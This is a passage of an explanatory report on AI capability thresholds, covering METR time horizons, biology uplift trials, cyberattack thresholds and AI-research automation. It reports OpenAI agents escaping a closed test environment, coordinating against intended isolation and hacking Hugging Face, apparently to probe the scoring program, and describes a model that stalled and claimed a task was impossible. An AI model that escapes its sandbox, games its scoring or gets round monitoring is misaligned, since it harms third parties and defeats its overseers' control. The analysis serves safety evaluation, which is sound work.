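METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, but with very different horizons. It expects a single model's horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. For instance, a model might have a horizon of 16 hours for programming but only 10 minutes for a job that depends on reading a screen. Although both horizons are measured in the same unit, knowing one would give little idea of the other.

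Real work also differs from test tasks in the same domain. Kwa and colleagues scored tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks of equal length, but they improved at similar rates on messy and tidy tasks. METR later found that agents performed substantially worse when people judged their output as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

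Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated the gap from data OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those on Google's. At OpenAI's ratio, an 80% horizon of 4 hours would shrink to about 7 minutes. Naam inferred the METR-style figures from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so some of the gap may come from that conversion. Epoch AI's own trial also suggests a gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's daily work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

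Even within software, human time is an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A sudden jump from 3 to 30 minutes would look like a breakthrough on METR's chart but require only a modest improvement in the model.

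### Easy for people and hard for models

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test by Google researchers, has 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the researchers tested 18 models on them.

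The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When the researchers required correct answers across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, those models averaged 86%. Some decline is expected, because a model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with text.

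These results are weak evidence of how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five leading models had got it wrong in four tries, and they looked for failures that would seem absurd. Kwa and colleagues had criticised this kind of selection for biasing comparisons in favour of people. Selecting questions this way is still a sound method for establishing that the gaps exist.

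Difficult mathematics shows the opposite pattern. On Tier 4, the hardest tier of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, the best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated. AI has also been used on problems without known answers. Kelly and colleagues cite formally verified, AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Mathematicians had worked on the original Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, since 1859.

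No one could have placed a proof of that hypothesis on METR's scale beforehand, because no person had ever completed one. The easy questions can be placed on the scale, but models fail them more often than the curve predicts. If counting mugs takes a person 10 seconds, the model with a 16-hour horizon and a slope of 0.7 should fail about once in 6,000 tries. The best models failed 2% to 4% of the time on Humanity's First Exam. The comparison is unfair to METR, because its tasks are mostly text and it does not claim that its horizons apply to pictures. But it does show that a long software horizon is not evidence that a model can do everything that takes people less time.

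How the errors matter to a safety team depends on who can correct them. Someone using a model to plan an attack can correct a miscount by looking at the picture and counting the mugs, but a model that has to deceive its monitors for weeks without help may not recover from one absurd mistake.

### Which decisions human time can support

The main argument for measuring tasks in human time is that it gives easy and hard tasks a common unit. A single benchmark cannot compare GPT-2 with GPT-5, because GPT-2 would score near zero on questions hard enough for GPT-5. In human time, the increase from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to about 3 hours for GPT-5 is 5,400-fold, although Fithian's result means that GPT-5 is not 5,400 times as capable in any deeper sense. The Epoch Capabilities Index also spans many benchmarks, but its points have no meaning outside the index, while an hour of an engineer's work is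 easy to picture.

Human time has also remained a useful measure of progress on software work through several changes of model type, long after individual benchmarks stopped being informative. Kwa and colleagues found the exponential trend again on SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of programming problems. Forecasts based on the trend have erred mainly by underestimating progress. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. By early March, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours.

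The horizon's growth rate is more certain than its level, so the horizon is best suited to deciding how often to test. A model's successor six months later would have a horizon about 2.6 times as long if the doubling time is 131 days, and about 4.2 times as long if it is 89 days. A company that tested every six months and planned to strengthen its safeguards at a horizon of 40 hours would therefore need a warning level of roughly 10 to 15 hours. It should not rely on the horizon to determine whether a model has passed 40 hours, because error in the human times alone could mean the true figure is 17 or 92 hours.

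A very short horizon can also help rule out a threat, provided the threat requires long stretches of the kind of work METR tests. However, the 50% horizon can understate the risk from an attacker who can retry. The model in the example has only a 20% chance of completing a 64-hour task, but ten independent attempts would give an attacker an 89% chance of at least one success. The chance would be lower if the model failed at some tasks every time, as GPT-5 did, but an attacker who can retry still does not need a success rate as high as 50%. A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs the agent to succeed much more often than that.

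The measure does not capture threats made up of many short tasks. METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a group could divide them up. That is a sensible definition of difficulty, but a thousand copies of a model could finish them all in an afternoon. A company worried about the volume of harmful work would also need to measure speed and cost.

Human task time is even less useful for assessing biological weapons risk, because a novice may get stuck on a step that takes a specialist two minutes. For AI research, the time horizon measures engineering ability better than the ability to choose what to work on. Evaluators need other evidence of that second ability, and much of it is inside the AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) depended heavily on confidential material, most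 of which Anthropic removed from the published version.

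## Biological weapons thresholds: outscoring experts and helping novices

In biology, evaluators have compared models with experts on written questions and have run trials in which novices attempt a task with or without a model. By 2025, leading models had outscored the experts on the written questions, so the trials can help test whether outscoring experts is a sign of danger.

### Models against virologists

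The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), published in 2025 by Götting and colleagues, covers practical problems in a virology laboratory, such as why an experiment has failed. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which exclude explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker must select all the true ones and no false ones.

Expert virologists set the human baseline by answering questions in their own specialities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. Their average score was about 22%. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of them.

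The all-or-nothing scoring partly explains why the experts' mark is so low, and it magnifies small differences. Suppose a question has five statements and an expert judges each one correctly 74% of the time. If the judgments are independent, the expert gets all five right only 22% of the time. A model that judges each statement correctly 85% of the time would score 44%, twice the expert's mark, although its advantage on individual statements is much smaller.

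The experts' mark soon stopped distinguishing between new models. In May 2025 Anthropic called the test saturated because even its older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had passed the mark. Developers still use the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) placed the new Beam model among the highest scorers on the 107 questions without images, where experts had averaged 21.1%. It described the test as a measure of knowledge relevant to risk, not of the ability to carry out an attack.

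### Trials with novices

Anthropic directly measured uplift before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and Zhang and colleagues did so with the VCT and other tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised laboratory trial by the research organisation Active Site. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer trial from Amazon, which studied plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks.

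| Trial | Participants | Task | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Groups of 8 to 10 | Write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon in up to two days | Basic internet resources | Average score of 63% with Opus 4, 25% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 people for the written tests, 47 for programming tasks | Eight sets of biology tasks | Internet without language models | 27.7% on the VCT with models, 5.1% without |
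| Hong and colleagues | 153 people with little laboratory experience | Eight weeks of laboratory work | Internet without language models | 5.2% completed the core tasks with models, 6.6% without |
| Gupta and colleagues | Non-experts with limited training in the relevant science | Write or revise an attack plan | Public tools, including a search engine | Confirmed uplift only for radiological weapons |

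In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with models outscored the experts on the VCT. Across all tasks, access to models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%. But only ten people took the written tests, and models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a test of molecular biology, for example, models alone scored 49%, while novices with models scored 25%.

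The Active Site trial tested whether such gains carry over to a laboratory. Participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial randomly gave 77 of them access to leading models without safety classifiers, while the other 76 had only the internet. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

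Four people with models and five without completed the three core tasks. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely. On one of the tasks, growing cells, 69% succeeded with models and 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

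Gupta and colleagues tested separately whether a model helps people write plans and whether it helps them improve plans they have already written. One group wrote plans with a model and another wrote them without. A third wrote plans without a model, then revised them with one the next day. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. By one measure, the model gave expert-level instructions for all four kinds of weapon, but the trial did not confirm a material gain for biological weapons.

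### Why test scores and trials disagree

Written tests don't measure hands-on skill. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in words.

Novices may also not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. Experts write the VCT's questions in technical language and include the relevant details. By contrast, 40% of participants in Active Site's model group never uploaded an image to a model.

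Bad advice from the models mattered as well. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 paper by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, re-examined one of the trial's tasks. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, which made hands-on work look like the main obstacle. But the participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable combination of materials and method in their last attempt. The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore have been as high as 41%, not 21%. The other participants might have had a lower success rate even with good advice, since those who avoided the models' mistakes may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

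Jia, Bostock and Mak warn in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* against relying on inexperience for protection, because the simplest path to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Active Site's results partly support them. More than half of the internet group grew cells, which the researchers had expected to be much harder for novices. But only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, so the full sequence remained a serious obstacle.

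The models tested in a trial also soon become outdated. METR, one of whose researchers was a senior author of the Active Site study, counted four frontier model launches during the trial. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the important mistakes and handled poorly written questions better. A trial of mid-2025 models is therefore weak evidence that current models are safe.

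Small trials can easily miss moderate effects. Active Site had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the much lower rate it observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant a rise in the success rate from about 7% to 12%. An 80% chance of detecting that rise would require more than 300 people in each group.

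The trials also used different kinds of novice. Zhang and colleagues gave the written tests to people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy, while half of Active Site's participants studied biological sciences. Gupta and colleagues' biological trial excluded anyone who had completed a biology degree. None of these groups exactly matches the attacker in Anthropic's threshold, who may have a science degree.

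Comparing models with experts mainly risks a false alarm. Active Site chose its models partly for their high VCT scores, but those models did not measurably help novices complete the core tasks. The comparison can also miss a danger. Novices with only the internet scored 5% on the VCT, so a model that scored 15% could triple a novice's score and still score well below the experts.

The main risk with laboratory trials is that they miss a danger, because they are small and slow and their participants may use the models badly. Trials of written plans can overstate the danger, because a better plan may still fail. In Anthropic's trial of written plans, access to Opus 4 more than doubled the average score, but every participant made critical errors.

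Even an accurate measure of uplift would not directly give the size of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future laboratory trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### Anthropic's decision in May 2025

Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4 needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it required for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or use such weapons. Its main results included the following.

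| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above it |
| 33 questions about biological weapons | At least as good as experts on 27 | Better than experts on 17 |
| Four sets of laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% to rule the threshold out, above 80% to indicate that a model had reached it | 83% and 72%, with five attempts |
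| Uplift trial | Acceptable up to 2.8 times the control group's score, significant added risk from 5 times | 2.53 times |

The comparisons with experts gave conflicting results. Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released without the stronger protections, would have needed them if the VCT were the only test. Opus 4 would not have needed them based on the 33 weapons questions alone, on which it scored slightly lower than Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic considered the weapons questions an unreliable test because people had to grade the answers.

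The uplift result was under the lower line, but the margin was small for a trial with so few people. If the control group had averaged 20% instead of 25%, the same score with Opus 4 would have been more than three times the control average. The trial could fail to clear a model, but it could not show that one had crossed the upper line, because even a perfect score would have been only four times the control group's actual average. A perfect score would also have been only 75 percentage points above that average, and Anthropic's alternative line for raw uplift was 80 points.

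Anthropic judged Opus 4 too close to the threshold to rule out the need for ASL-3 protections. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company applied them as a precaution, without determining that they were necessary, and might withdraw them later. Anthropic had begun preparing them after releasing Sonnet 3.7, when it expected a future model would soon require them.

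The main safeguard was a set of real-time classifiers that blocked a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of prohibited, borderline and acceptable requests. It concentrated on stopping universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get past a model's protections, because an attacker would need repeated help over a long project. To protect the model's weights, the company limited how quickly data could leave its systems and required two people to authorise certain actions.

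### What "cannot rule out" prevents and costs

Under the rule Anthropic followed, a company applies safeguards once tests no longer show that a model is below the threshold, even without proof that it is above. If a company sets its threshold at a doubling of novices' success in the laboratory, it would apply safeguards after Active Site's trial. Slightly fewer people succeeded with models than without them, but the confidence interval extends to 2.62, so the trial has not ruled out a doubling. A company that waited for proof of a doubling would not act on the same result.

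This rule limits the harm that a poor human comparison can do. When a model outscores experts, the company loses one reason to think the model is safe and has to find better evidence or add safeguards. If the experts' score was too low, the company will probably add an unnecessary safeguard rather than leave a dangerous model unprotected. But the rule doesn't stop a company from treating any score below the experts' as proof of safety. Such a company would still clear the model that scored 15% on the VCT and tripled a novice's score.

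The Active Site trial suggests that the precaution for Opus 4 may have been unnecessary, since Opus 4 was among the models available to participants, but the trial was too small to be conclusive. Taking the precaution early also gave Anthropic time to improve its safeguards before it had stronger evidence of danger. In 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon.

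The safeguards also burden legitimate users. Anthropic expected its classifiers to block some harmless requests and to require moderately more computing power. The restrictions on the later Claude Fable 5 were much broader. Anthropic wrote that the model passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the less capable Opus 5, and so "isn't yet usable for professional biology research". The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of restricted biology questions "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic plans to give vetted biologists fuller access.

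The rule also requires tests that can clear a model, and these are becoming scarce. METR notes that companies could once use biology benchmarks to help rule out risks because models did worse than experts, but models now outperform experts on most of these benchmarks. It proposes laboratory trials about twice a year, with benchmarks to cover the models released in between. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and the VCT an estimated $0.4 million, but METR considers skilled staff a bigger constraint than money.

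Similar doubts now apply to Anthropic's higher threshold, which covers models that can replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Under a strict version of "cannot rule out", that much doubt might have been a reason to apply the higher threshold's safeguards. Better evidence will be hard to get, because teams of experts are harder to recruit than novices and success in developing something new is harder to define.

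## Cyberattack thresholds and uneven ability

Companies can test hacking ability more directly than the ability to make a biological weapon, by giving a model a copy of real software in a closed environment and seeing whether it can break in. In 2026, such tests led to one major decision at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, both about models that still fell short of people at other work.

### From Mythos Preview to Astra

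On 7 April, Anthropic released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected technology and security companies. It feared that the model would make large-scale attacks more likely (Nolan, 2026) and wanted to help defenders strengthen critical systems. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), no AI company had restricted a new model this way before, and OpenAI was preparing a similar limited release.

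Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, described Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model similar to Claude Opus 4.6. It had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that it outperformed Opus 4.6 broadly, but Anthropic restricted it because of one skill, finding these flaws.

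Mythos Preview also found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the model had found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. The model took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 to find the attack, which effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, the expected work needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, and HAWK was not yet in use. The researcher who supervised the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

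A second project showed how uneven the model's ability was. Anthropic asked it to improve on the best known attack against a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The model first said repeatedly that this was impossible, then looked for easy results and tried to switch to another cipher. A researcher had to keep telling it to find something worth publishing. It eventually produced an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The model surpassed experts' published results but fell short of experts at choosing a worthwhile problem and persisting with it, which is part of their job.

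Earlier in July, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their closed environment during a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training for two weeks.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached Critical, the top cybersecurity level in its framework. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that the new monitoring system used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. The company also delayed its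 largest planned training run until 28 August.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's general release two days later, with stronger safeguards. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work. In November, the company introduced a specialised security model, described in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, and expanded access for trusted defenders.

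Even a later version of Astra fell short of an employee's standard in a trial on Epoch AI's own daily work. A threshold that required a model to match an ordinary employee would therefore not have covered Astra, which OpenAI already considered capable of severe harm.

### A threshold that describes a feat

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it meets either of two conditions, neither of which mentions a novice or an expert. The first is that it can find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems and develop working methods of exploiting them, all without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal.

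This made the threshold easier to apply, because evaluators could ask a model for something close to the feat and check whether the result worked. OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, which involves developing exploits for known flaws, and it scored 100%. Since Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, the company built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Experts then had Astra examine a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working exploits. OpenAI did not need to recruit a comparison group or decide how good an expert had to be.

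The company moved from "cannot rule out" to a definite finding in 25 days. In biology, Anthropic had protected Claude Opus 4 without ever determining that the protections were necessary. The difference is partly because a working exploit is much easier to demonstrate safely than a working biological weapon.

Words such as "many" and "hardened" still leave room for judgment. OpenAI's examples of new flaws came mainly from one browser and one operating system, so the company had to judge that the results would apply to many critical systems. The Michael Dukakis Institute objects that OpenAI both wrote the threshold and assessed the model against it, so outsiders cannot tell how "Critical" compares with other developers' levels. Comparing the model with people would not solve this problem, because the company would still choose the people and the tasks.

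### Had an earlier model already crossed it?

The Hugging Face attack led several specialists to argue that OpenAI had reached Critical before Astra. If so, the framework would have required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean...* (Nolan, 2026) quoted Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who said an unreleased model in the attack looked "awfully like" it met the criteria. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, agreed on a plain reading but added that the flaws in this attack might not satisfy the phrase "all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about the rating and said it was reviewing the incident.

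In its August statement, OpenAI wrote that it had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower High level. That does not settle the dispute, because Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, attributed only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and named an unreleased internal model as the main one involved. OpenAI later called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, which implies that it had not rated the internal model Critical.

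The threshold also does not specify how many copies of a model may take part. The attack is weaker evidence about what a single copy could do, because hundreds of agents cooperated in it. But no person guided the agents, and anyone with enough computing power can run many copies, so the group's performance is a better measure of the danger.

In an earlier dispute, in February, critics said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the protections against misbehaviour that its framework required for models rated High. OpenAI replied that those protections were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not been shown to do. Requiring a second ability can delay a safeguard much as requiring all-round human ability can. But both disputes were over wording that did not compare the model with people, so if OpenAI did act late, the human comparison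 was not the cause.

### Removing the dangerous skill

If hacking were a separate skill, a developer could leave it out and keep everything else. The Chinese company Moonshot tried to reduce hacking ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. It also trained a comparison version with that material included. Moonshot tested how often models could exploit real software flaws.

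| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, with the material removed | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points, but the released model still scored almost 48 points higher than its predecessor, so most of the improvement remained. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot kept general programming tasks in both versions. A model that gets better at reading code and working out why a program fails will probably get better at attacking programs too. This supports the view that dangerous skills improve along with general ability, as the general factor across AI models also suggests.

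The effect looks larger on other scales. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. Models had three attempts at each task, and if those attempts were independent, the success rate on a single attempt would have fallen from about 54% to 43%. The removal cancelled about 17% of the gain over Kimi K3 when measured in percentage points, and about 27% when measured on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for its index.

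The high score has other possible explanations. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stages that follow a model's initial training on a large body of data. Moonshot removed material only from later stages, so both versions could draw on whatever Kimi K3 had already learned about security. Further training may have taught them to use that knowledge better. The filter may also have missed relevant material, since ordinary code contains many repairs to security flaws. To test these explanations, a developer would have to filter the data from the beginning of training.

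Hacking is also unusually close to programming, an ability Moonshot wanted to keep, so the result provides little evidence about whether a developer could remove knowledge of dangerous biological viruses from a model that writes software.

Even programming and hacking ability do not improve at the same rate. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. But Moonshot, its developer, says the model is still worse at hacking than closed models that had been public for at least three months. British and American government institutes had already found a wide gap for Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged about 76% on ExploitBench, and TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports 32% for Kimi K3. The Decoder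 suggests that distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, may explain the gap. A model trained this way could learn ordinary work from the other model's answers but little about hacking if the other model usually refused hacking requests.

Abilities that improve together also may not reach human level at the same time. Suppose AI models' hacking ability is always two years ahead of their office work. Scores on the two would be closely correlated across successive models, but a threshold that depended on office work would still be met two years after hacking reached human level.

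### Many copies and many attempts

Comparing a model with one person leaves out how many copies can run, how fast they work and how little each attempt costs. In the Hugging Face incident, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that communicated with each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack.

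The first message on the agents' main channel dates from the evening of 8 July, and by the afternoon of 11 July roughly 700 agents were taking part in the attack. No employer could assemble a team of that size in three days. If each agent had worked for only 24 hours, the total would be 16,800 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work for one person.

METR found that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Testing one agent at a time would not have shown what the group could do.

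The same agents made the basic mistake of assuming that the test's scoring program would check whether they had obtained their answers in the intended way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never included such a check. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring program worked. The agents were still harmful to Hugging Face despite misjudging their own situation.

Many copies can also succeed without cooperating. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

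chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate per attempt | Chance after 10 attempts | Chance after 300 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 10% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 26% | 2,995 |

An attacker can make up for a model's low success rate by running it many times. If a model succeeds 1% of the time and each attempt costs $10, 300 attempts would cost $3,000 and give the attacker a better chance than a single try by an expert who succeeds half the time. An average can also hide a rare success. According to Forkast, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step network attack, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

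The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but copies of one model tend to fail for the same reasons. Suppose half of the targets are impossible for a model to break into, and it has a 2% chance per attempt against the rest. Its average success rate is still 1%, but 300 attempts on a randomly chosen target give it only about a 50% chance of success. In the extreme case, the model always succeeds against 1% of targets and never against the others, so repeated attempts don't improve its chance of success.

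The formula can instead underestimate a group's chance of success when agents share what they learn, because later attempts may be more likely to succeed than the first. Repeated attempts also give defenders more chances to notice an attack. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of setting off an alarm, 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of setting off at least one.

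## AI research thresholds: replacing researchers and speeding up progress

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have thresholds for models that could take over or speed up AI research. Anthropic says in its policy that faster AI research could cause other dangers, such as new weapons, to develop very quickly. Its threshold also covers research in fields such as energy and robotics, but for now the company evaluates only AI research, which it finds easier to assess.

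OpenAI could confirm that Astra was dangerously good at hacking by having it break into a browser. But no single demonstration can show whether models are replacing researchers, so evaluators have to look at how a whole company works and how fast its models improve.

### From one junior researcher to the whole staff

Version 2 of Anthropic's policy described a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Since version 3, in February 2026, the policy has compared models with the company's entire research staff. Under version 3.4, a model must be able to replace all of them at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. A model that could do everything a new employee does, but could not decide what the company should study next, would meet the old description but not the new one. The threshold is also met if the rate of AI progress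 doubles for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research.

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Part of its evidence was a survey of employees who used its models. METR reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

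METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own evaluations and the absence of public reports of automated research supported this conclusion. But it objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that progress could accelerate greatly before research was fully automated. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, such as internal test suites.

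People find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. METR (2026) timed open-source developers in early 2025 and found that they took 19% longer on tasks with AI than without it. In a later study, some of the same developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. The true gain may have been larger, because the experiment may have missed the developers and tasks that benefited most. Some developers reported very high speed-ups, but METR had already found such reports unreliable.

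A survey also has to distinguish speed from value, as METR (2026) did in a later questionnaire. An employee might use AI to make a chart in 10 minutes that would have taken two hours by hand. That is twelve times faster, but the company gains little if the employee would not have made the chart without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* recommends questioning employees who understand these distinctions, even if they are not a representative sample, and correcting for low-value work.

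### Speeding up work without replacing anyone

A model can greatly increase a team's output while every member keeps a job. If it speeds up a share s of the work k times, and the rest takes as long as before, output rises by this factor:

gain = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If a project needs 100 hours of work and a model speeds up 80 of those hours tenfold, they shrink to 8. The other 20 hours are unchanged, so the project takes 28 hours and the team's output rises by a factor of about 3.6.

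| Share of work the model speeds up | Gain if that work goes 2 times faster | 10 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

The last column shows how the remaining work limits the gain. A model that did 80% of the work instantly could raise output at most fivefold.

Anthropic's code shows why the formula is hard to apply. As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

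Suppose coding took half of researchers' time before AI. If each project still needed the same mix of coding and other work, even instant coding could only double the number of projects and the amount of code. An eightfold increase in code therefore means the mix has changed, perhaps because researchers now try ideas that were once too much trouble to program.

In a note published by METR (2026), Thomas Kwa used a model that allows for such a change. The model raises the increase in code to the power of coding's original share of the time. An eightfold increase and a share of one half give 8^0.5, or a gain of about 2.8. Other versions gave figures between 2.3 and 2.9. All the versions assume that the new code is as good as the old. If half of the new code were worthless, the formula would give a gain of 2. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

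The gain can also be large when a model is good at some research tasks and bad at others. For example, an agent might complete 80% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs but only 20% of those that involve writing difficult code.

A researcher who uses the agent splits the working day equally between those two kinds of task. If each success saves all the time the task would have taken, and failures waste no time, the researcher is left with 20% of the monitoring and 80% of the coding. That is half of the original work, so output doubles. In practice the gain would be smaller, because someone has to check which attempts succeeded. The same agent would still fail 80% of the coding tasks if it had to replace the researcher.

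### From faster work to faster progress
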